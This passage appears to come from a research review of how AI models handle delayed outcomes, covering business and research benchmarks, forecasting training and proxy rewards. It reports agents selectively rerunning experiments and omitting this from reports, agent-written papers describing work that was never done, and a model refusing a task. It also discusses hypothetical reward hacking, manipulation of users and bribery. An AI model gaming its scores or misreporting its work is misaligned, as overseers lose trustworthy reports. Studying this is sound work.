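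Models ordered both too little and too much. In the case above, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a congested port but then stopped ordering by sea, because it counted 104 units stuck in transit as usable stock. It ended with four weeks of empty shelves. The reference program kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by paying for air freight, fixing its shipping rates for four weeks and ordering 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and customers wanted about 20 a week.

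Some of the shortfall may still reflect missing information. The reference program had the exact probabilities that governed the hidden problems, while the models had only a description in words. *STOCKTAKE* tests whether a model acts on a correct diagnosis, but it can't test whether the model recognises damage it caused, because the model's orders can't affect the hidden problems.

The benchmarks' results differ most on how often models identify the problem. Models named at least 84% of the hidden problems in *STOCKTAKE*, but in SMB Bench they connected falling orders to their own short deliveries in only 21% of the relevant quarters. This is probably because *STOCKTAKE* describes the possible problems in advance and requires a diagnosis every week. In SMB Bench, a model has to think of the question unprompted and look for the answer in decisions it made weeks earlier, in conversations it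 can no longer see. In both benchmarks, models often failed to make a good decision even after a correct diagnosis.

### Other explanations for the low scores

None of these experiments compares two models that differ only in how quickly their training rewards arrived, so the low scores don't show that fast rewards caused the weakness. The software around a model can also have a large effect on its scores. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on CEO-Bench when they worked through their developers' own coding tools. On SMB Bench, Gemini 4 Argon often tried to save more notes at once than the system allowed. In 15 of its 54 quarters, it went at least 40 days without saving any, and its profits suffered.

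Better instructions also helped more than training. On the development business, Qwen3.8-27B lost an average of $8,599 with basic instructions and made $1,216 with the researchers' rules, partly because it completed more of its quarters. Training added another $1,203. The model could evidently carry out much of a good policy when given one. Training on quick rewards may have left it with little practice at working out such policies itself, but the problem may also have been too little knowledge of wholesale vegetables.

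The simulations exaggerate some difficulties and leave out others. Bansal and colleagues kept 18 of 42 candidate tasks. They rejected delayed effects that cost an inattentive buyer less than 0.25% of normal revenue in most of the businesses, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how often such effects matter in ordinary trade. All six businesses follow the same simulated rules, and the training result is based on a single test business.

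Tests with real companies would be more convincing, but they take a long time. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. A model can rank well over three days by spending very little, and that is too short a time for a business to win back a customer or lose one permanently.

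## Does research judgement lag behind checkable skill?

A week of research shows little about whether a team chose the right question, but research also involves smaller decisions that the team can check much sooner. Suppose a team wants to find out why a language model gives worse answers late in a long conversation. The team must choose its next experiment, and it often has the result overnight. It must also interpret the results, for example by deciding whether a two-point improvement is real or luck, which a few repeated runs can usually settle.

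A model could be good at some of these decisions and poor at others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they are concerned that most evidence about AI automating AI research comes from tasks with easily verifiable results.

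### Choosing the next experiment

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments when a separate agent does the programming. Each of the 8 tasks sets a problem from AI development, such as selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The model describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results. The model then proposes another experiment, and the cycle repeats until the run has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed.

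The researchers also paid 24 experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts per task. The best expert attempt at each task served as the baseline. If that expert needed 40 processor hours to reach a score and a model needed 20 to reach the same score, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because multipliers often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The model refused one of the tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changed the result.

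Models can therefore choose experiments very well when someone gives them the problem and a clear measure of success. Scoring usually took less than 10 minutes, and a model could learn from a bad choice within the same run. To see how much the clear measure helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it in four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their own scores.

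The experts were better at interpreting results. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component with no precedent in the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a known method. The lack of new components may be due more to the projects' 40-hour length than to the limits of AI.

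### Why the two trends differ

The best models' compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled every 3.0 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also report a *performance multiplier*, which compares final scores regardless of how much computing a model needed to reach them. A simple starting solution counts as 0 and the best expert's final score as 1. This measure doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

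The measures can differ this much because extra compute improves the score less and less. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to the score, and the expert finishes at 1.0 after 40 hours.

| | Hours to reach 1.0 | Compute multiplier | Final score after 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 40 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Earlier model | 20 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Later model | 10 | 4 | 1.2 |

The later model has twice the compute multiplier of the earlier one, but its final score is only 9% higher.

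Under the same assumption, one measure could accelerate while the other grows steadily. Doubling a final score from 0.25 to 0.5 is equivalent to 2.5 doublings of compute, and doubling it again to 1 is equivalent to 5 more. If final scores doubled at a constant pace, the compute multiplier would therefore grow faster and faster. Real learning curves are less regular, so this probably explains only part of the difference. The trend in final scores is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 8.4 to 29.8 months, so some acceleration could have gone undetected.

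A lab short of processors would care most about the compute multiplier. Final scores are more relevant to whether models find better solutions than people do, and progress on them looks slower.

### Choosing what to study

Choosing a research direction is harder to test because nobody can score the choice by running a program. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used researchers' opinions instead. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and recruited 10 researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to rate them. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that a researcher preferred.

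Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and the other models' agreement rates were within the range expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. A more common measure of agreement gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs.

Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. The instructions told researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models did so anyway when both proposals in a pair answered the same one. This caused some of Claude Fable 5's errors. The model scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same set-up, it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs.

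The labels also record only what experts preferred, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. The experts had about 10 minutes per proposal, including the discussion. If they undervalued an unusual idea that would have worked, a model that recognised its promise would have scored lower.

Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This fits the argument that a model needs practice at choosing its own projects to develop taste. But the models' questions could still have been good, even if most were no better than a leading scholar's.

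### Whole research projects

In most of the tests so far, evaluators gave the model a well-defined problem or a short list of options. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a model was meant for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and credits for graphics processors. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

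One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

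Criticism from an AI reviewer did not help the agents much. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they treated a fatal weakness in the data much like a minor problem of wording. The stock managers in *STOCKTAKE* also often diagnosed the problem correctly but responded badly.

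The evaluation covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, reports an expert's objection that tighter controls in the software around the model would have prevented some of the failures. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's coding software, they saw nearly all the same problems.

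Agents also struggled when scientists specified more of the project in advance. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark in which scientists at American national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for following up their own work and listed conditions that a good paper must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

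### Rediscovering a known method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gave agents an open-ended task with a numerical score: invent a training method that improves on a strong existing one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compared the results with SDPO, a recently published method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 processor hours and no internet access.

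On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training, and comparing scores after similar amounts of time reduced the figure to 15%. The improvement seemed to come from methods it had copied. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and used the luckiest results. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's report didn't mention its own repeats.

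The models may have lacked more than good ideas. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, partly rebuilt the method but still fell short of the original result. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded. Many human researchers with the same resources would probably also fail to invent a training method that matched it.

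### Epoch's own work

Epoch also tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this still counts as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement.

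In one example, GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted the results of a pilot experiment it ran on other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

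Epoch's choice of tasks makes this result look somewhat worse for the models. By October, it had removed a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough for Epoch to automate part of that work. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

### Whether the gap is growing

Models clearly do better in some kinds of research than in others, but there is much less evidence that the gap is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to measure performance in both kinds of research more than once. The author-graded projects tested models from one period, and newer models have since replaced them.

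The TASTE results offer some support for the idea that the gap is growing. Baig and colleagues tested models released over roughly ten months from October 2025, and most scored close to chance. METR's time horizon grew severalfold over the same period. But each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, which could hide moderate progress.

TasteVal allows a more direct comparison because two models attempted the same four tasks with and without a visible score. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5.0, the compute multiplier grew 8-fold with the score visible and about 9.5-fold with it hidden. Hiding the score made both models worse, but it did not reduce the newer model's multiplier by a larger proportion.

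Epoch's results also suggest fast progress on less defined work. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, compared with 65% for Claude Fable 5.1 in October, though the two rounds may not be fully comparable. Scores have also risen rapidly on the Remote Labor Index, whose freelance projects need human graders. For now, there is better evidence that research judgement lags behind checkable skill than that the gap is growing.

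### Delay, checking or disagreement

Research judgement could be harder to learn because the value of research appears late, its quality is hard to check, and experts disagree about what is good. The difficulty of checking quality seems to explain the most. In TasteVal, models did best when the score was visible and seemed to do worse on the same problems when it was hidden. Epoch saw a similar difference between defined and open-ended tasks.

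InnovationEval doesn't fit this explanation well, because its agents had a score and still failed. They could tell whether the score had gone up, but they couldn't tell from it which new idea to try, and they exploited its random variation. In the author-graded projects, the AI reviewer provided a useful check that the agents didn't use well. Developers can reward a higher score more easily than they can reward an agent for giving up on an idea at the right time, or for spending another day testing one that looks weak.

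Disagreement among experts probably matters most when choosing a direction. Before the discussions in TASTE, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. Suppose each proposal pair has a truly better member, and each researcher independently identifies it with probability $q$. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2+(1-q)^2 = 0.53$$

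which gives a $q$ of about 0.62. A label that is right 62% of the time carries only about 0.04 bits of information about which proposal is better. Training on such labels would need a great many of them, and they would also teach the model any prejudices that the researchers share.

However, noisy labels don't explain Claude Fable 5's low score. For the final set of pairs, where agreement is 77%, the same calculation gives a $q$ of about 0.87, so a model that always identified the better proposal would score about 87%, well above Claude Fable 5's 60%.

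Resolution delay is the hardest explanation to assess, because none of these tests waited for a late result. Delay can't have hidden the agents' mistakes in the two NeurIPS projects, because other researchers noticed them as soon as they read the papers. It could still have affected training, if models have rarely received a reward that depended on whether a question proved worth asking. To test this, researchers could carry out both proposals in each pair and compare what they had led to several years later. That would take far more than 10 minutes of an expert's time per proposal, and the models tested would be long out of date by the time the results arrived.

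## Can models learn from real outcomes that arrive late?

Forecasting is the clearest case of training on outcomes that arrive late. A model reads today's news and estimates the probability that a government will lift a tariff by March, and the outcome is known in March. The step delay is short, but the resolution delay can be weeks or years.

Developers can train a model on real outcomes in two ways. In *live training*, the model forecasts future events, and the program stores each forecast and updates the model when the event resolves. In *training on past events*, the program takes questions that have already resolved, shows the model only information available at an earlier date, and scores the forecast at once. This method provides thousands of results without waiting, but it works only if later information is really hidden from the model.

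### A reward for honest probabilities

The usual reward is the negative Brier score,

$$R = -(p-y)^2$$

where $p$ is the model's probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is $q$, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = -q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2 = -(p-q)^2-q(1-q)$$

The forecast affects only the term $-(p-q)^2$, which is highest when $p$ equals $q$. The model therefore does best on average by reporting the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. For an event with a 70% chance, the rewards are:

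| Forecast | If it happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

If the penalty were the unsquared gap between $p$ and $y$, exaggerated forecasts would score better than honest ones. A forecast of 100% would average −0.30, while an honest forecast of 70% would average −0.42.

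An honest forecast scores better only on average, though. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 90% will score better than the honest 70% seven times out of ten. It takes about 84 independent events before the honest forecast leads by two standard errors.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can spoil the incentive. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and all the forecasts in a group are close to 70%. Training pushes the forecasts up if the event happens and down if it doesn't. Without the division, the downward push is 7/3 as strong as the upward one, because the Brier reward is steeper on that side, but it occurs only 3/7 as often. The two cancel on average, and the model stays at 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the pushes equally strong, so the more frequent upward pushes outweigh the downward ones and the model drifts towards certainty.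 *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for questions with several possible answers, where the division can also make forecasts too cautious.

A proper reward can also lead to unhelpful habits. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that had to name an outcome and give its confidence. When trained on the Brier reward alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples, because a correct guess made with low confidence earned little reward. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4%.

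### Training on events that have already happened

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In later runs, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model trained on each question only once, in chronological order, because it learned the answers when questions were repeated.

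The researchers compared GRPO, GRPO without the division, and two other methods. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched to Chinese mid-answer. Penalties for such text reduced the problem.

The most accurate version used ReMax, a method that subtracts a baseline from the reward without dividing, and combined seven forecasts per question. Its average Brier score on 1,265 later questions was 0.190 (lower is better). The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices at the same moment scored 0.151. Together, training and combining forecasts closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

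In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,120 training questions from news published before each forecast date, with outcomes due in days to several weeks. A separate model that they did not train read later news and decided what had happened. The reward was the *log score*, which is $\log p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p)$ if it doesn't. It is also strictly proper but penalises confident mistakes more heavily. They used GRPO with four forecasts per question and no division.

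On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model gave 0.239, so the gain didn't come from repeated sampling. A model seven times as large scored 0.211.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five strictly proper rewards on 7,076 training questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days. All five improved the model. The last row of the table shows the version trained on the Brier reward. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often the events happen.

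| Test questions | Model size | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 14 billion | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| 293 from Metaculus | 32 billion | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| 500 generated from news | 32 billion | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |
| 965 generated from news | 120 billion | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |

The rows aren't comparable because some sets of questions are harder than others. Within each row, the gain in calibration is large. It is less clear how much better the models became at telling likely events from unlikely ones. After training, the 120-billion-parameter model had a 75.1% chance of giving a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, up slightly from 72.5%. Only 28.5% of the events happened, and the trained model gave low probabilities more often, so some of the improvement may have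 come from learning that most things people ask about don't happen.

Ye and colleagues provide better evidence that models can learn more than caution from outcomes. Their model searched a collection of dated news articles for evidence, and training raised the share of questions on which its top choice was right from 41.6% to 50.5%. When they gave evidence gathered by the original or trained model to the other, they found that training had improved both the search and the use of the evidence.

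### Training on tomorrow's news

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system for live training. Every day it generates about 2,047 questions from 72 websites and keeps 500, spread across subjects. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on a certain day. At 20:00 the model searches the web and makes four separate forecasts for each question. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, adds the Brier rewards to the stored runs and updates the model with GRPO.

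Han and colleagues trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in this way for eight days. They tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, and accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. On a separate benchmark with multiple-choice and numerical questions, the trained models beat their untrained versions and, in some cases, GPT-5.4 with web search.

The experiment shows that a training program can store runs and reward them later. But the delay was only a day, so the experiment doesn't show how well this works when the outcome takes a year to arrive. The models could also find betting odds online, so some of the gain may have come from learning to use other people's forecasts.

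### Hiding the future

In live training, the answer can't leak because it doesn't exist yet. For past events, developers have to reconstruct what people knew at the time. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show that this is difficult in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One page, supposedly from 14 January, mentioned the prize. Search results can also reveal later events when the pages are correctly dated, because search engines rank old pages using newer information. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute.

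The model may also have learned about an event in pretraining, since stated knowledge cutoffs are unreliable. Its release date is a safer limit, and Ye and colleagues trained only on forecasts dated after it. A leak in a test inflates the model's score, but a leak in training is worse because it rewards the model for finding leaks, which won't help it forecast events that haven't happened yet.

Training on later events can reveal the answers to questions about earlier ones. A model that has learned who won an election can easily "predict" who won the primary. Training on questions in chronological order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that it teaches only short-range forecasting, because a model that has just learned what happened up to May gets no practice at predicting events in June from what people knew in January.

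### Old forecasts and a changed model

A different problem with live training is that the model has changed by the time the outcome arrives, while a policy-gradient update is meant to use runs from the current model. In FutureWorld, each day's forecasts begin half an hour before the previous day's outcomes arrive, so after the first day, each batch trains a model one update newer than the one that produced it. With 90-day questions and daily updates, the gap would be about 90 updates.

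GRPO can correct for small differences between the old and new models by comparing each token's probability under the two. But it limits the correction, because large corrections make training unstable. Under the limit in the Polymarket study, a token in a good run has no further effect once the new model is 20% likelier to write it than the old model was. Much of an old run could therefore contribute nothing to training.

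In forecasting, the developer can work around this by storing each question with the evidence available that day, then asking the current model to forecast it again once the outcome is known. This turns live training into training on past events, with a trustworthy record of what was known at the time. The developer still has to wait for the outcome and make sure the current model hasn't learned it elsewhere.

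### Many questions, few outcomes

Ye and colleagues asked a model about each event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. The model did better than one trained on a single date per event. But the tasks still had only 1,028 outcomes between them, and those outcomes were not all independent, because many events share causes.

Suppose a model is forecasting American politics in 2025 from September 2024, when the presidential election could go either way. A calibrated model has to average over both results. A model that forecasts as if one candidate were certain to win has an even chance of being right. If that candidate wins, it will do better than the calibrated model on hundreds of questions, and training on them would repeatedly reinforce a lucky guess. The 84 events needed to favour a calibrated 70% over 90% have to be independent, and 84 questions that depend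 on one election are closer to a single event.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that rewarding a model based on the one outcome that occurred can encourage reasoning that rationalises that outcome. Training on several periods with different surprises should reduce both problems, but it requires waiting for each new period to pass.

### Questions that can resolve early only as yes

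Some questions also resolve sooner for one answer than for the other. "Will X happen by 2030?" can resolve as yes any day before the deadline, but it usually can't resolve as no until the deadline passes.

Suppose a developer collected 1,000 such questions at the start of 2025, each about an event with an 8% chance of happening in each of the five years to the end of 2029. About 400 of the events will happen by the deadline. At the end of 2026, about 160 have happened, and the other 840 questions are still open. If the developer trains only on the resolved questions, every answer is yes, so the Brier reward will teach the model to answer 100%, although the true chance was 40%.

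The bias can go the other way. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If that question had resolved by 2025, the answer had to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another could be inferred from the date they resolved.

Their remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by now. Turtel and colleagues did this in their Polymarket test by keeping only questions whose original closing date had passed. This removes the bias but also excludes every question with a distant deadline. To practise five-year forecasts today, a model would need questions from 2021 and no knowledge of anything since, or the developer would have to wait for newer questions to resolve.

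FutureWorld avoids the 2030 problem by choosing questions that should resolve the next day, so its models get no practice at longer forecasts. It also discards questions that have no available answer at 20:30. Over five days, it discarded 35.65% of questions for this reason. Some had resolved but the website hadn't yet published the result, and others were about postponed or cancelled events. Discarding these gives the model less practice at predicting delays, which matter a lot in long projects.

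### Predicting and deciding

A forecast usually doesn't affect the event, so every possible forecast can be scored against one outcome. If four runs put the probability that a tariff will be removed at 20%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the program can assign a reward to each as soon as the government acts, which provides the comparison between runs that GRPO needs.

GRPO compares several runs of the same task, but a real decision produces only one outcome. If a company chooses one of two suppliers, it learns how that supplier performed over the next two years but never sees how the other would have done. Giving GRPO a group of four runs would require repeating the same two years four times, which is possible only in a simulation.

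Asking for forecasts about each option doesn't fully solve the problem. A model could predict whether deliveries will be on time with supplier A and with supplier B, but only the forecast for the supplier the company picks can be checked. Past choices can also mislead the model. Suppose shops mostly cut prices when demand is weak. A model might correctly predict poor sales after a price cut, then wrongly advise a shop never to cut prices, even if sales would have been worse without the cut.

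Experiments help when a decision comes up often. A shop can offer a discount to randomly chosen customers and compare them with the rest. But a company can't randomise a one-off decision like moving to a new database, and other companies that moved probably differed from it in many ways. Training on forecasts may still improve such decisions by teaching the model what usually happens, but it doesn't directly reward the model for choosing well.

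### Learning from years of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose that agents should learn from the consequences of their own actions over months or years, in one long stream of experience instead of many short tasks. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and activity for months, and a science agent could run experiments in search of a new material. A step could be useless or even harmful at first but still worthwhile for its later results.

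The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton object to rewards that an expert assigns by judging an action before anyone has seen its consequences, because an agent trained on them can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. MONA uses such rewards, and its designers consider this limit part of what makes it safe.

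The agent could learn before the stream ends by using temporal-difference learning to estimate future rewards and a *world model* to predict the effects of its actions. For example, a health assistant might predict how recommending a gym or a podcast would change a person's sleep. The world model could also estimate what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, though it might be badly wrong about actions the agent has rarely tried.

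The evidence for the proposal comes mostly from domains where feedback is fast and exact. Silver and Sutton's leading example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. A health assistant can't generate data about someone's sleep at that scale. Silver and Sutton accept that experience in the physical world takes time, as in drug trials, and suggest that this delay may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

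The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a sufficiently capable agent would exploit any of these rewards. If the reward counts a user's steps, the agent could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If the goal is to learn Spanish over five years, the agent could bribe the examiner.

Silver and Sutton would let users' feedback adjust how the reward combines the measurements, so that people could correct a bad reward when they noticed harm. They admit that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. Byrnes replies that an agent could coerce or manipulate the user into giving good feedback, and that choosing among many rewards doesn't help if all of them are dangerous. Rewarding only what happens in the next hour would reduce the danger, but it would give up the long-term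 planning that the proposal is meant to produce. He thinks MONA is too limiting for the same reason, and agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably need long-term goals.

Much depends on whether people can still correct the agent when they notice something is wrong. Byrnes's argument is about agents far more capable than those of 2025, and he thinks the language models of that time behaved better because they had learned from human text. But the Spanish reward could go wrong even without bribery. An agent could drill the user on exam questions every month, earn excellent rewards for five years, and leave the user unable to hold a conversation in Spanish.

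## Can an early signal stand in for a late outcome?

The exam scores in the Spanish example are a *proxy*, an early, measurable signal used in place of the outcome people want. Developers who can't wait years for a result have to reward a proxy. Early signals are harmless when they only add hints to a real final reward, but when they replace it, they are sound only under conditions that training tends to break.

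### Adding hints without changing the goal

Suppose an agent is repairing a program, and the developer pays a bonus of 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass. The agent could earn any amount by breaking a test and repairing it over and over. *Potential-based shaping* removes this loophole. The developer picks a function $\Phi$, the *potential*, that estimates how promising each situation is, and adds this to the reward for each step:

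$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation before the step and $s'$ is the situation after it. If $\Phi$ is a tenth of the number of passing tests and $\gamma$ is 1, breaking a test subtracts 0.1 from the reward and repairing it adds 0.1, so the loop adds no net reward.

The same cancellation happens over any run. Adding up the discounted hints over $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

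because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the developer sets the potential of the final situation to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and that depends only on where the run started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. This holds even if the potential is badly wrong, though a bad potential can slow learning. The most useful potential is the expected return itself, which gives steps much the same rewards as RUDDER does.

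Shaping doesn't help basic GRPO. All runs in a group start from the same state, so their total rewards all fall by the same $\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group's mean cancels this change. Only methods that assign credit to steps separately can benefit.

Shaping also can't replace a late outcome. If the outcome takes a year, the hints given in the meantime add up to the same total for every run, so on their own they don't favour any policy. The developer could keep the final potential instead of setting it to zero, but then the run earns $\Phi(s_T)$, and the model learns to reach situations with high estimated value. MONA's approval is an estimate that replaces later rewards in this way.

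### When a proxy can replace the outcome

Medical researchers often judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because survival takes too long to observe. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for such substitutes, or *surrogates*. Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the outcome. In symbols,

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

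where $W$ is the treatment, $Y$ the late outcome, $S$ the early signals and $X$ what we knew about the patient beforehand. For a model in training, this means that its action may affect the outcome only through the early signal.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signals $S$ and traits measured before treatment $X$ into one prediction of the late outcome $Y$, $E[Y \mid S, X]$. Their method needs two conditions besides Prentice's. Treatment must be random, or at least unrelated to how people would have fared without it once we account for $X$. And the early signals must predict the outcome in the new setting just as they did in the past data.

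Suppose a company trains a model to answer support tickets and wants customers to stay for another year. In its past data, 80% of customers stayed when their ticket closed within a day, and 60% stayed when it took longer. The company uses these figures to reward the model a day after each ticket opens. The model could learn either of two policies.

| Policy | Tickets closed within a day | Predicted to stay | Actually stay |
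|---|---|---|---|
| Close every ticket unsolved | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Solve every ticket, slowly | 50% | 70% | 85% |

The prediction for the second policy is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%. Training on the proxy therefore leads to the first policy, which keeps fewer than half as many customers as the second.

Prentice's condition fails here because solving a problem affects whether the customer stays, however long the solution takes. In the past data, staff rarely closed a ticket without solving the problem, so fast closure was a fair sign of good service, but under the new policy it no longer is. The past data may also exaggerate the value of speed, since tickets for easy problems close quickly and come from customers who were already fairly content. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden common causes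 like this can violate the condition even when the whole effect passes through the early signals.

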